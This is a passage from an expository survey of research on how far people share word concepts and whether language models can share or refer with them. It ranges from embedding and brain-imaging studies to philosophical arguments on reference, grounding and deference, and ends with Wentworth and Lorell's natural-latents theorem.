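Another approach is to compare people's own definitions of a word. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to complete sentences such as "A plant is..." for nine concepts: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. Each definition had to be 100 to 150 characters long. A neural network turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers left out the opening words so that they wouldn't make the definitions look alike.

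For each concept, the researchers compared every person's definition with everyone else's. They call the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, *sharedness*. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Even definitions of a rose and a jacket would score about 0.67 on this scale, and definitions of a rose and a flower would score about 0.80, slightly above the average for "plant". The researchers warn that this comparison is only approximate, because the network may make finer distinctions in some areas of vocabulary than in others.

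Their other measure, *idiosyncrasy*, is the share of the variation in these distances that comes from some people being consistently farther from everyone else than others are. It ranged from 65% for "game" to 73% for "jacket". Durstewitz and Buehler think this supports the claim that people have stable personal versions of a concept. But each person defined each concept only once. If Tom writes an unusual definition of "game" because he is in a hurry, that one definition will be far from the other 124 and raise the score. We would need his definition from another day to know whether the difference is stable.

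The researchers also tested whether a person's definition of a word could predict which examples they would choose. Participants read two descriptions, such as a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot, and chose the one that better matched their idea of a plant. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when they were based on somebody else's definition, so using a person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points.

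Predicting the more popular answer for everyone would have done better. According to the published counts, it would have been right 71.9% of the time, although nobody could have known the popular answers beforehand. For these questions, knowing what most people would choose was more useful than knowing how a particular person defined the word. This somewhat supports the worry that people's definitions are a poor guide to how they apply a word. However, choosing the more typical example isn't quite the same as applying a word, since nobody doubts that oaks and orchids are both plants.

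### Abstract words and brain scans

People seem to agree less about abstract words. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, studied 90 words with 20 adults. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, these were Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to abstractions such as "relationship" and "effect". The researchers used people's ratings to work out which words each person treated as close in meaning, and also recorded their brain responses to the words. People differed more on more abstract words.

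One likely reason is that people can see and touch chairs, which gives them similar evidence about what a chair is, but they learn a word like "relationship" mostly from hearing other people talk and from their own lives. Even so, people agreed only moderately about concrete words. Lupyan and colleagues report that when people sorted these words by similarity, the correlation between sortings rarely exceeded 0.5. Durstewitz and Buehler expected people to agree more about natural kinds, such as plants, than about clothing or games, but found no such difference. They tested only three concepts of each type, and four fifths of their participants were not native English speakers, so this is weak evidence against the general pattern.

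A single word can have several senses, and people divide these up differently. In *Individual differences in word senses* (2022), participants sorted sentences containing the same word by what the word meant in each. Their average agreement across 24 such tasks was below an established threshold for acceptable agreement. Lupyan and colleagues found that people fit three distinct profiles, depending on which meanings of "energy" they accepted as their own.

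Researchers often measure what a word means to people by averaging their ratings of it. *Consensus Paper*, on research into abstract concepts, warns that this hides individual differences. If half of a group rate a word as very abstract and half as very concrete, the average falls in the middle, although nobody rated it there. Lupyan and colleagues found many words whose ratings have two separate peaks like this.

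Brain imaging provides evidence that doesn't depend on people choosing an answer. *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* trained a program to identify, from a person's brain activity, which concrete noun they were thinking about. For the people whose nouns it identified best, the program was less accurate when trained on other people's brain activity rather than their own.

Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025), in *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, tried to measure what is distinctive about how each person's brain represents concepts. According to *Open reviews* (2025), their participants listened to about two hours of spoken stories. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each person's brain activity from features of the words they hear. The model's weights indicate which features each part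 of the brain responds to, and together act as a kind of fingerprint. Durstewitz and Buehler report that these fingerprints explained over 30% of the variance within the same person but less than 2% in other people, and that social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people.

This suggests that the differences aren't just random scanner noise, which wouldn't reappear in the same person. But it is difficult to infer what people mean by a word from their brain responses. Nora may respond strongly to words about family because she misses hers, even though she agrees with Tom about who counts as a cousin. Two people might also have different brain responses to a word even if they would say all the same things about it.

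### Differences between languages

All of this variation occurs among speakers who share a language. Lewis and colleagues compared 35 languages using embeddings of single words. These embeddings give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so the distance between two words indicates how closely they are associated in that language. Lewis and colleagues trained a separate network on the Wikipedia articles in each language. They could then check, for example, whether words that are close together in Persian are also close together in Finnish, without matching the numbers themselves.

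The languages organised words more similarly within areas of meaning than across them, and gave concrete words more similar positions than abstract ones. Lewis and colleagues divided words into ten bands by concreteness and found a correlation of 0.82 between concreteness and similarity across languages. Even among 22 basic words, including "water" and "sun", 20 had more similar associations in languages spoken closer together.

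An earlier study by Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan found no relationship between how concrete a word is and how similar its meaning is across languages. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of words and comparisons. Thompson and colleagues took words from 21 selected areas of meaning and compared each only with its 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis and colleagues sampled 10,000 words and compared each with all the others. So concrete words could have more stable positions in the vocabulary as a whole without having more stable immediate neighbours.

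Lewis and colleagues also analysed 38,500 essays written in English for a language test. Essays by people with the same native language were more alike than essays by people with different ones, though the difference was smaller among writers with high scores. The researchers suggest that people write English with a "semantic accent", using associations from their first language.

It is hard to tell from the essays whether the writers differ in their associations or only in their circumstances. They all answered the same 28 questions, but someone from a country where families eat together every evening will probably mention food more often when writing about family, whatever language they grew up with. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that such experiences may be one source of the differences. They think word-for-word translation fails because associations differ, even when it is clear which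 objects the words refer to, and they don't claim that speakers of different languages refer to different things.

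## Arguments on whether a language model can share our concepts

Two people can use "seal" for the same animals even if one thinks seals are rather like whales and the other thinks they are rather like penguins. A language model trained only on text has never seen, heard or smelt a seal, so its conception of seals may be stranger than either of theirs. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's word "seal" can still refer to seals.

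### A text predictor and a medical chatbot

Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) compares two systems that take in and produce only text. One is GPT-3, an early language model that continued whatever text it received. The other is an imagined chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Butlin argues that the chatbot could share our concepts but GPT-3 could not, because the two systems have different jobs.

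On his account, a descriptive representation's function is to carry information about how things are, and what the parts of a system represent depends on what the whole system is for. The medical chatbot can do its job well only if it keeps track of patients' bodies, so it will probably form internal records, such as one that a patient has a red patch of skin on one calf. If the patient has no such patch, the record is wrong, which helps explain why the chatbot recommends the wrong cream.

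GPT-3's function was to produce likely continuations of a text. To do that, it needed information about words, their order and which ones tend to follow others, but Butlin sees no reason to think it needed information about skin. One objection is that GPT-3 got 64.3% of the answers right on a trivia test, and if it can answer that Richard I was king of England before John, it seems to have some information about kings. Butlin thinks we can explain such answers by supposing only that GPT-3 represents sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common. One of his reasons is that we would expect GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions. This isn't a very strong reason, since people repeat popular misconceptions too, and their false beliefs are still about the world.

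A hospital could also use GPT-3 to diagnose patients. Butlin replies that this use wouldn't change what GPT-3 represents, because a function can only affect what an artefact represents if it shaped how the artefact was made or modified. Similarly, using a dictionary as a doorstop doesn't change what its words mean, because they weren't chosen for that purpose.

Having a concept of skin takes more than representing skin. Butlin adds Gareth Evans's condition that someone who can think that their skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that their skin is green and that the plant is red. An animal that can represent a fruit as green and a bug as blue might meet this condition weakly, by representing a fruit as blue only when a blue fruit is in front of it. A stronger version requires forming new combinations without such a stimulus. Butlin expects a good medical chatbot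 to do this, because it has to consider possibilities. When a patient mentions a rash, the chatbot may hypothesize that the patient has shingles and choose its next questions to test that hypothesis.

### Three routes to the same content

The chatbot would then use the word "rash" to express some concept, but perhaps not ours. Butlin describes three accounts of how people get the content of their concepts from one another, and argues that each would also apply to chatbots.

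The first is deference. Suppose a patient has a rash where someone drew on their arm with a marker pen, and the chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo. The patient corrects it, and it stops using "tattoo" for such drawings. Butlin counts a disposition to change in this way as deference, and designers would want it, since a chatbot that resisted ordinary usage would do its job badly. But Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, notes that most current language models do not add what users type to their training data, so anything a model picks up in a chat stays in that chat, and the patient may have to correct it again in the next one. We would probably still say that a very forgetful person defers to others, even if they needed frequent reminders.

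On the second account, the Schroeters', speakers share a concept when their uses of a word form a chain, with each use treated as being on the same topic as the last. The chatbot would join the chain for "shingles" by treating the patient's word as referring to the same disease as its own, unless something suggested the patient was using the word oddly.

Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan offer the third account, on which a concept's content depends on what it tracks. Someone who can't recognise the call of a curlew, a wading bird, may rely on a friend who always says when they hear one. That person's concept then tracks curlews through the friend. A chatbot could likewise track headaches through patients, if it had an internal symbol that became active when they reported headaches. Patients are sometimes wrong about their symptoms, but the account allows for mistakes, because people also make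 them when they use concepts.

The chatbot would still have an unusual conception of headaches. It might know a great deal about their causes and treatment without ever having had one, whereas most people have had headaches but don't know much about what causes or treats them. Some philosophers think that nobody can have the concept of pain or of red without the experience. Butlin replies with the example of Mary, an imaginary scientist who has learned all about colour in a black-and-white room. She seems able to wonder what seeing red is like before she leaves the room, so she must have some concept that she expresses with "red". He also mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but learned English, took a degree and wrote books. Another of his examples is Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, who can certainly understand a sentence about someone kicking a penalty.

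These examples show that a person can share our concepts without a particular sense or part of the body, but not that a thinker could share them without any senses or body at all. Butlin also accepts that a chatbot may differ from other speakers more than Keller or Clark does. His argument therefore depends mostly on externalism. If someone can have the concept of arthritis despite an incomplete or mistaken understanding of it, anyone who denies that the chatbot shares our concepts has to explain why its gaps matter more than Alf's.

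### Which side of the line today's assistants are on

Developers now use preference tuning to turn text predictors into assistants, which merges Butlin's two systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that tuning on people's ratings can give a model functions that concern the world. Raters are often told to prefer truthful answers, and an answer's truth depends on more than which words usually follow which. A tuned model that gives a likely but false answer therefore fails to perform one of its functions. By Butlin's own standard, tuning differs from using a dictionary as a doorstop, because the ratings changed the model itself.

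The argument depends on the quality of the ratings. If raters can't tell which of two answers is true and choose the one that sounds better informed, they train the model to sound well informed. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation needn't be accurate most of the time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than missing a real predator. But their alarms evolved because there sometimes was a predator. Similarly, for the argument to work, the truth must have affected the ratings at least some of the time. This seems likely for questions that raters can check, and less likely for questions about, say, medieval tax law.

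In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that internal states that help the model produce true answers survive tuning because they carry information that matters for success. So tuning doesn't have to create a representation of skin. It can preserve a state that formed earlier, as long as it does so because of the information that state carries.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in some narrow areas. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, seems to have developed an internal representation of the board, which helps it predict legal moves. Butlin could reply that the moves in the text fully determine the state of the board, whereas nothing in a medical textbook determines what is on a particular patient's calf.

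It also matters which part of a system the developers trained. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to divide an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Nobody trained the model on whether the robot came back with an apple, so they conclude that connecting the model to a robot doesn't contribute to the meaning of its words. The same reasoning applies to Butlin's medical chatbot. If a company built one by giving instructions to a plain text predictor, without adjusting the predictor based on patients' actual illnesses, the product would have a medical function but the model inside it might not. The important difference between chatbots is therefore how their models were trained.

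### Whether a model needs senses

Many people suspect the real difficulty is that a model has no senses. Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which symbols lead only to more symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never come across a coconut, so its signals for "coconut" don't seem to mean anything to it.

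The word "grounding" is common in this debate, but people use it for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and movements, as represented in the same system |
| Relational | Other words |
| Communicative | Another speaker's interpretation |
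| Epistemic | A store of facts |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly to the world. The other kinds connect it to more representations, and we can ask how each of those comes to be about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether a network has senses is a separate question from whether its states are about things in the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look and taste of coconuts, but it would have no more direct contact with coconuts than a language model does, because it would learn only from other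 people's experiences. The comparison works, but a sceptic can accept it and conclude that neither network's states are about coconuts.

For an internal state to represent something in the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that it be causally connected to that thing, perhaps very indirectly, and that training or evolution selected it for the information it carries. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they have heard of it from others, and a model's training text contains a great deal of such testimony. Tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers provides the selection. Some models that process images do worse by this standard than a tuned text model. CLIP, for example, was trained only to match pictures with captions.

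A reader commented on the blog post that a thermometer also correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they claim only that a model's states have content and deny that having content amounts to understanding. The claim that a model has *concepts* requires something more, such as Butlin's condition about recombining them.

### Reference inherited from the training text

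A speaker's words may refer to something even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. In *Do Language Models Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that ants at a picnic accidentally trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a text message with the same words arrives from Lucy, who is taking a logic class. Lucy has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this, while the ants haven't said anything. Yet that sentence may be all Lucy has ever read about Peano. She couldn't tell him from any other logician, and what she believes about him is actually true of Gödel.

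Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Lucy differs from the ants because she belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, not because of what she knows. They think a model that is trained on the same sentence and produces it again probably belongs to that community too, because it looks much more like Lucy than like the ants. They answer the objection that form alone can't determine meaning by arguing that the strings in the training text are more than forms, since they have a history of use by people who were talking about Peano.

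Mandelkern and Linzen's final example is Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to exchange text through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would say that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy has a human brain, and when he writes "Get me out of here!", we naturally assume that he wants to get out. A model that produces the same words may not want anything. The example therefore does not rule out the objection that Mandelkern and Linzen themselves consider the most promising, that a model has no intentions.

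Koch tries to answer this objection while assuming, for the sake of argument, that models have no mental states. His answer is about what words refer to, which he distinguishes from what a speaker is trying to talk about. Kripke held that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it as their source did. Koch thinks people don't need this intention each time they use the name, since they mostly use names automatically. He thinks that once someone has picked up a name, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently.

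When a speaker first learns a name, however, something has to connect their later uses of it with other people's. In humans, this is a general intention to use the name as others do. Koch argues that training makes this connection in a model, because it makes the model use words as they are used in the texts. Kripke required the intention because he wanted to exclude people who name an aardvark "Napoleon", and a network trained to predict human text can't decide to do that.

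This is plausible for rare names like "Peano". It is less clear for common ones like "Napoleon", which the training text uses for an emperor, a brandy and many pets. If Tom says "Napoleon slept badly", his intention determines whether he means the emperor or his neighbour's cat. For a model, the preceding text will often determine this, but if the model produced the sentence with no text before it, there might be nothing that does. Training can enable a model to continue every chain of uses without determining which one a particular sentence belongs to.

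Koch also considers Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. Evans was thinking of beliefs, but notebooks and computers can hold information too, and a model's information could consist of data about the words that surround the name. On this theory, a model's "Madagascar" refers to the island, despite Marco Polo's mistake about the name, because nearly everything under that name in the training text comes from people writing about the island.

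Koch then extends the argument to general words. "Water" applies to anything that is the same liquid as certain samples, and other philosophers have argued that many social words work in a similar way. Koch's list includes "money", "woman" and "point guard", a position in basketball. A model could inherit the reference of such a word from people who share the samples and the standard of sameness. But people disagree about the samples and the standard when they argue over who counts as a woman or what counts as a sandwich. The word may then have several references in the training text, and we can't tell from Koch's argument which one the model inherits.

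### The case that a model's words mean nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

Koch's own example helps their case. He says that if a random letter generator produces "Kripke was a philosopher", the result isn't a sentence of English, though it looks just like one. The most obvious thing missing is someone using the words. A language model is much more likely than the generator to produce these words, and it does so because people have written similar things, but neither fact seems to mean that someone is using them. Koch also quotes a related objection from Fintan Mallory, that whatever causal chain connects a chatbot's output to its training data, the chatbot does not maintain the chain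 by intentionally repeating anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deference can take the place of intentions, though externalists may hope that it can. The case of Alf, the arthritis patient, shows why this is a serious difficulty for externalists. Alf accepted the doctor's correction because he had been trying to talk about arthritis, the disease that doctors treat, and he learned that he had said something false about it. A phone's keyboard also changes its suggestions when someone corrects it, but nobody thinks it was trying to talk about a disease. If deference is just a disposition to change after correction, the keyboard has it too, but if deference also requires aiming to use the word correctly, it depends on an intention and can't replace intentions.

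Butlin could answer that the keyboard doesn't keep track of diseases, recombine its representations or draw conclusions from them. This difference gives us some reason to treat the chatbot's deference as more than a change of habit. Whether it amounts to an intention depends on what an intention is. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that the intention can't be very demanding even in people, since hardly anyone thinks about their speech community while asking for the salt. They leave open whether a model could have such a modest intention.

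Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn true things from a model's output. This is consistent with their view, because people can also learn from tree rings, which nobody wrote. Their view therefore has smaller practical consequences than their paper's title suggests. A patient who reads that a rash is probably shingles can act on this even if the words mean something only to the patient.

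Another doubt is about how a model reaches its conclusions. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes two styles of computation. In the first, a step such as "it's a raven" to "it's black" is reliable only because of facts about ravens. In the second, a step such as "all As are Bs" and "this is an A" to "this is a B" works whatever the As and Bs are. Human reasoning with concepts uses both styles, but a basic deep network, trained to give certain outputs for certain inputs, has only the first. A chatbot might therefore recombine words fluently using a vast number of special-purpose steps. It is hard to tell which style a chatbot uses from its answers about ravens, since either would give the right ones. Questions with invented words would be better evidence, because the network can't have learned any facts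 specific to those words.

### Names that a model makes up

A new name can't inherit its reference from earlier speakers. Suppose Nora gives an assistant a table of rainfall measurements from 600 villages. The assistant reports that 40 of them form an unusual group, calls them "the Harrow cluster", and adds that the Harrow cluster has become drier since 1990. Nora can check whether this is true. The name seems to refer to those 40 villages, although nobody used it with that meaning in the training text.

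In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise the novel reference problem for the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding any content. They think this view can explain how a model produces new sentences, since these may get their meaning from words that people have already used, but that it has more difficulty explaining how a model produces new names for new things.

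They point out that we could easily explain such names if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think a system has these attitudes if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. On their view, even quite simple creatures could have attitudes, and consciousness isn't required. An interpretationist can therefore say that the assistant intended to name the 40 villages. This would cast doubt on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, but only for people who accept interpretationism.

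Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, and that its users could then take it up. A sceptic might say that the naming happens only when Nora takes up the name. But suppose she never reads the report, and another program reads it, looks up "the Harrow cluster" and orders water tanks for the right 40 villages. The sceptic then has to say that the name referred to nothing and that one program merely passed a label to another. This position is consistent, but it fits badly with the way we treat files and databases, where we say that a label stands for a village even if a program assigned it.

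### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes largely from conceptual role, that is, from how a concept relates to other internal states. They conclude that we can find out whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by considering its architecture, training data or training objective.

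This conflicts directly with Butlin's inference from what GPT-3 was trained to do to what it could represent. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a pure text predictor might have a concept of skin, provided its internal states are related to one another in the way ours are. Their view also fits what models are good at. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that connections between words are a language model's "stock in trade", even if connections between words and the world are harder to explain.

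The main difficulty is that relations alone don't settle what a model's states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière review evidence that the arrangement of colour words inside models resembles the arrangement of colours. Given a few colour names with the numbers computers use for those colours, GPT-3 did well at giving the numbers for other names. But mappings of this kind are easy to find between any two sets of things, so resemblance alone can't make the model's states about colours. Many different networks of concepts could be equally coherent, and something must explain why ours fits this world. Words like "and" may be an exception, because their meaning could consist entirely of their role in inference.

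### Applying the arguments to people who differ

If sharing a concept means sharing its content, a model can share human concepts even though people's beliefs vary. Ruth the forester and her neighbour Sam both have the concept of an elm, despite their different beliefs about elms. If a model's "elm" also refers to elms, by any of the routes above, the model shares the concept with both of them. Its beliefs about elms don't have to be closer to Ruth's than to Sam's, or match an average of the two.

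Sharing a concept might instead require having similar conceptions. A model would then lack the human concept of a penguin if its judgements about penguins differed too much from Nora's, but the same standard would apply to other people. In the similarity experiment, two people were unlikely to fall into the same cluster for any of the politicians. If sharing a concept required belonging to the same cluster, most pairs of Americans would not share a concept of Abraham Lincoln, and a test that excluded the model on this basis would also exclude most of Nora's neighbours.

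A defender of the test could set the limit lower, so that every pair of people passes and only the model fails. This would be consistent, and a model could turn out to differ from every person by more than any two people differ from each other. But we would have to measure this, and we would also need a reason for drawing the line there other than wanting to exclude the model. One possible practical reason is that differences large enough to make people misunderstand each other matter in a way that smaller ones don't.

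The defender could also say that the model differs from us in kind, since it has no experiences at all. Having a concept would then require experience rather than similarity. Someone born unable to feel pain would lack the concept of a headache, however well they could talk about other people's headaches. Some philosophers would accept that. But the requirement is much less plausible for "Abraham Lincoln", since nobody alive has met him and we still usually think historians have a concept of him.

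This argument shows that a very strict test is a bad test, but not that a model would pass a better one. Tom and a calculator both fail to match Nora's conception of penguins, but Tom's failure doesn't show that the calculator would pass a better test. The argument also doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because their test is about intention rather than similarity. Nora and Tom both intend to say something when they talk about penguins, however much their ideas of penguins differ.

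A model might fail the test of shared content as well. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's content is partly or wholly "alien", because its training rewarded different things from those that matter to people. The state a model uses with "sandwich" might cover sandwiches and a few other things that happened to help with prediction. The model could still give ordinary answers in ordinary cases and diverge only in strange ones. Nora and Tom disagree about hot dogs, but each can see what the other means, whereas we might not be able to recognise any principle behind the model's category.

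### Whose usage a model defers to

Deference gives a speaker the content of somebody else's concept, so it matters whom the speaker defers to. In London the first floor is the one above the ground floor, while in New York it is usually the ground floor. A model has learned from writers in both cities. If a Londoner asks it how many flights of stairs lead to a first-floor flat, it should follow British usage and answer "one". The model can change its usage from one question to the next. To do so, it needs to work out which community each question comes from, and it can ask if it can't tell.

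A human speaker usually belongs to a community by having grown up or lived in it, so Burge can take for granted whose usage determines what Alf means. A language model doesn't belong to a community in this way. Koch's argument suggests that it continues all the usages in its training text, while Butlin's tattoo example suggests that it defers to whoever is talking to it. Both can be true if training makes many usages available and the conversation determines which one applies. Bilingual people do something similar, and no one doubts that they have concepts.

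The idea that a model can follow each speaker's usage is harder to apply to disputes, because the parties mean to be talking about the same thing. If the model follows Nora's usage when it talks to her and Tom's when it talks to him, it will tell her that her voucher covers a hot dog and tell him that his doesn't. Both answers could be correct if Nora and Tom have slightly different concepts. But if there is a fact about what the voucher covers, the model has misled one of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that speakers may connect the same word with the world in different ways, and that they then have to negotiate a common usage. Nora and Tom can't do this in separate chats, because neither hears the other's side.

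The people who tune a model also influence whose usage it follows. If most of the raters think that hot dogs aren't sandwiches, they may mark "A hot dog is a sandwich" as untrue. Training meant to connect the model's words with the world then connects "sandwich" with these raters' idea of a sandwich. This makes little difference for words like "Paris" or "uranium", by which the raters mean the same as everybody else, but it can turn one group's usage of a disputed word into the standard of truth. Users can't easily find out when this has happened.

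Genuine deference is also selective. Alf accepted the correction from his doctor, but he might not have accepted it from a stranger. We could test a model by telling it that it has the wrong idea of arthritis, writing as a rheumatologist in one conversation and as someone with no medical expertise in another, and then checking whether it applies the correction to new patients. If it accepts the correction just as readily from anyone, it is probably just repeating the usage of whoever wrote last, and no particular group of speakers determines what it means by "arthritis".

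## Mathematical conditions for different learners to form the same concepts

When Nora and Tom hear "and then the fox jumped" in a story, they come to believe roughly the same thing about it, although no two brains are wired identically. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask how words can evoke matching mental content in minds that work differently internally. They call content that can be matched this way *interoperable*.

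Quine pointed out that two models of the world can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. If Nora's and Tom's brains were two such models, Tom's might contain nothing that corresponds to Nora's idea of a fox.

Children learn new words from a handful of examples, sometimes only one. Suppose a child sees images of a million bits each, and a word could mean any set of possible images. There would be 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible meanings, and if each example gave one bit of information, the child would need 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> examples to identify the right one. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a word can't have many candidate meanings, and that other people's minds must contain the same candidates.

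### Two conditions on a hidden variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose a kind of variable called a *natural latent* to explain when different learners form the same concepts. They treat each learner as having a probabilistic model that explains observations using *latents*, which are variables the learner doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. They divide the data into at least two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which could be two photographs of the same room.

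A latent *M* *mediates* between the parts if they are independent of each other given *M*:

> P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*) = P(*X*₁ | *M*) × P(*X*₂ | *M*)

*M* then accounts for everything the two parts have in common. A latent *R* is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that there are functions with

> *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it if any one patch is enough to work out the colour.

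Suppose Nora and Tom make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if *R* is a redundant latent in Nora's model and *M* is a mediating latent in Tom's, then *R* is a function of *M*. Knowing *M* is therefore enough to work out *R*, however different the two models are in other ways.

The proof is short when *R* has a limited number of possible values. Once we fix a value of *M*, the two parts of the data are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. They also always agree, so if *f*₁(*X*₁) takes a particular value with probability *p*, the probability that both take it is also *p*. Because they are independent, that probability is also *p*². So *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1, and *R* has just one possible value once we know *M*. The proof needs the assumption about predictions because the two functions always agree according to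 Nora's model, and the proof requires them to agree according to Tom's.

A natural latent meets both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of Alice, who draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Anyone can see the green lines in either picture, and given the green lines, neither picture contains information about the other's purple ones. If two learners each have a natural latent over the same data, each latent is a function of the other, so the latents differ only in how the learners label the values.

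Nora may want a guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever mediating latent Tom uses. If hers mediates, she gets this guarantee only if it is also redundant. Tom could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since either one trivially mediates between the two, so hers would have to be a function of each. The guarantee is only that a translation exists, and Nora and Tom would still have to find out which of their words go with which latents.

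### A coin flipped in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell use a coin example to show how the result works approximately. Carol thinks every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly, because someone who already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. The majority side is almost redundant, because both batches usually have the same one and are likely to differ only if the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.53. The bias falls in this range with a probability of 6%, and when it does, Carol has about one bit of uncertainty. Her average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits, and the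 exact calculation gives 0.058.

In the approximate theorem, the uncertainty about *R* once we know *M* is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so someone who knows the bias almost always knows the majority side. But a learner who tracks only the majority side can't recover the bias. The majority side doesn't mediate, because 900 heads in the first batch would lead us to expect more heads in the second than 510 would.

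The result fails if a feature shows up in only one batch. Suppose a lamp in the room is on for a random half of first batches, and the record of the second batch never mentions it. Nora's model has a latent for whether the lamp was on. Tom also expects it to be on half the time, but his only latent is the bias. The bias still mediates, since the lamp doesn't affect the flips. But knowing the bias doesn't help Tom guess whether the lamp was on, so Nora's latent isn't a function of his. The proof fails because the state of the lamp isn't a function of the second batch.

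We can apply the theorem to a simplified version of Nora and Tom's sandwich example. Let *X*₁ be what a food looks like and *X*₂ what people say when they order it. Suppose that each reveals the exact kind of food, such as a BLT, a hot dog or a taco, and that the two are independent once we know the kind. The kind of food is then a natural latent, and any mediating latent in either person's model determines it. Nora's and Tom's categories of sandwiches are both functions of the kind of food, so each person has enough information to work out how the other would classify any food. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer either category as the meaning of "sandwich". Neither is itself a natural latent, because if we know only that something is a sandwich, seeing bacon in it still helps us guess what the customer ordered.

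### Flowers and teacups

Wentworth and Lorell tried the idea on a well-known dataset of four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the runs as two learners. The theorem implied that knowing a flower's cluster in the second run would leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the first, and at most 0.444 bits the other way round. The actual uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions, compared with about 1.57 bits without knowledge of the other run.

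This was an easy test because both learners used the same program, flowers and four measurements. The program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation held automatically. The bounds also left out any difference between the two runs' predictions about new flowers.

Wentworth and Lorell's sketch for ordinary nouns uses a teacup made of many particles. The cup's shape stays the same, so someone could work it out from the particles' positions at any one moment. If the cup moves around randomly for long enough, its shape is the only thing about its early state that helps predict its much later state. The shape is therefore roughly a natural latent across moments. The cup's path through space is similarly a natural latent across particles, because if we know the shape, any one particle's path reveals the others'. Wentworth and Lorell guess that nouns like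 "teacup" refer to clusters of similar shapes, and verbs refer to clusters of similar paths, such as free fall.

They admit that the sketch has large gaps. The biggest is that they don't say which features of a shape determine its cluster, and two people who weigh height and width differently could draw the line between cups and bowls in different places. The sketch also doesn't cover adjectives or things that bend. Extending it to "rainbow" would be even harder, since people disagree about whether the word names an appearance or an event.

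### Noise and different predictions

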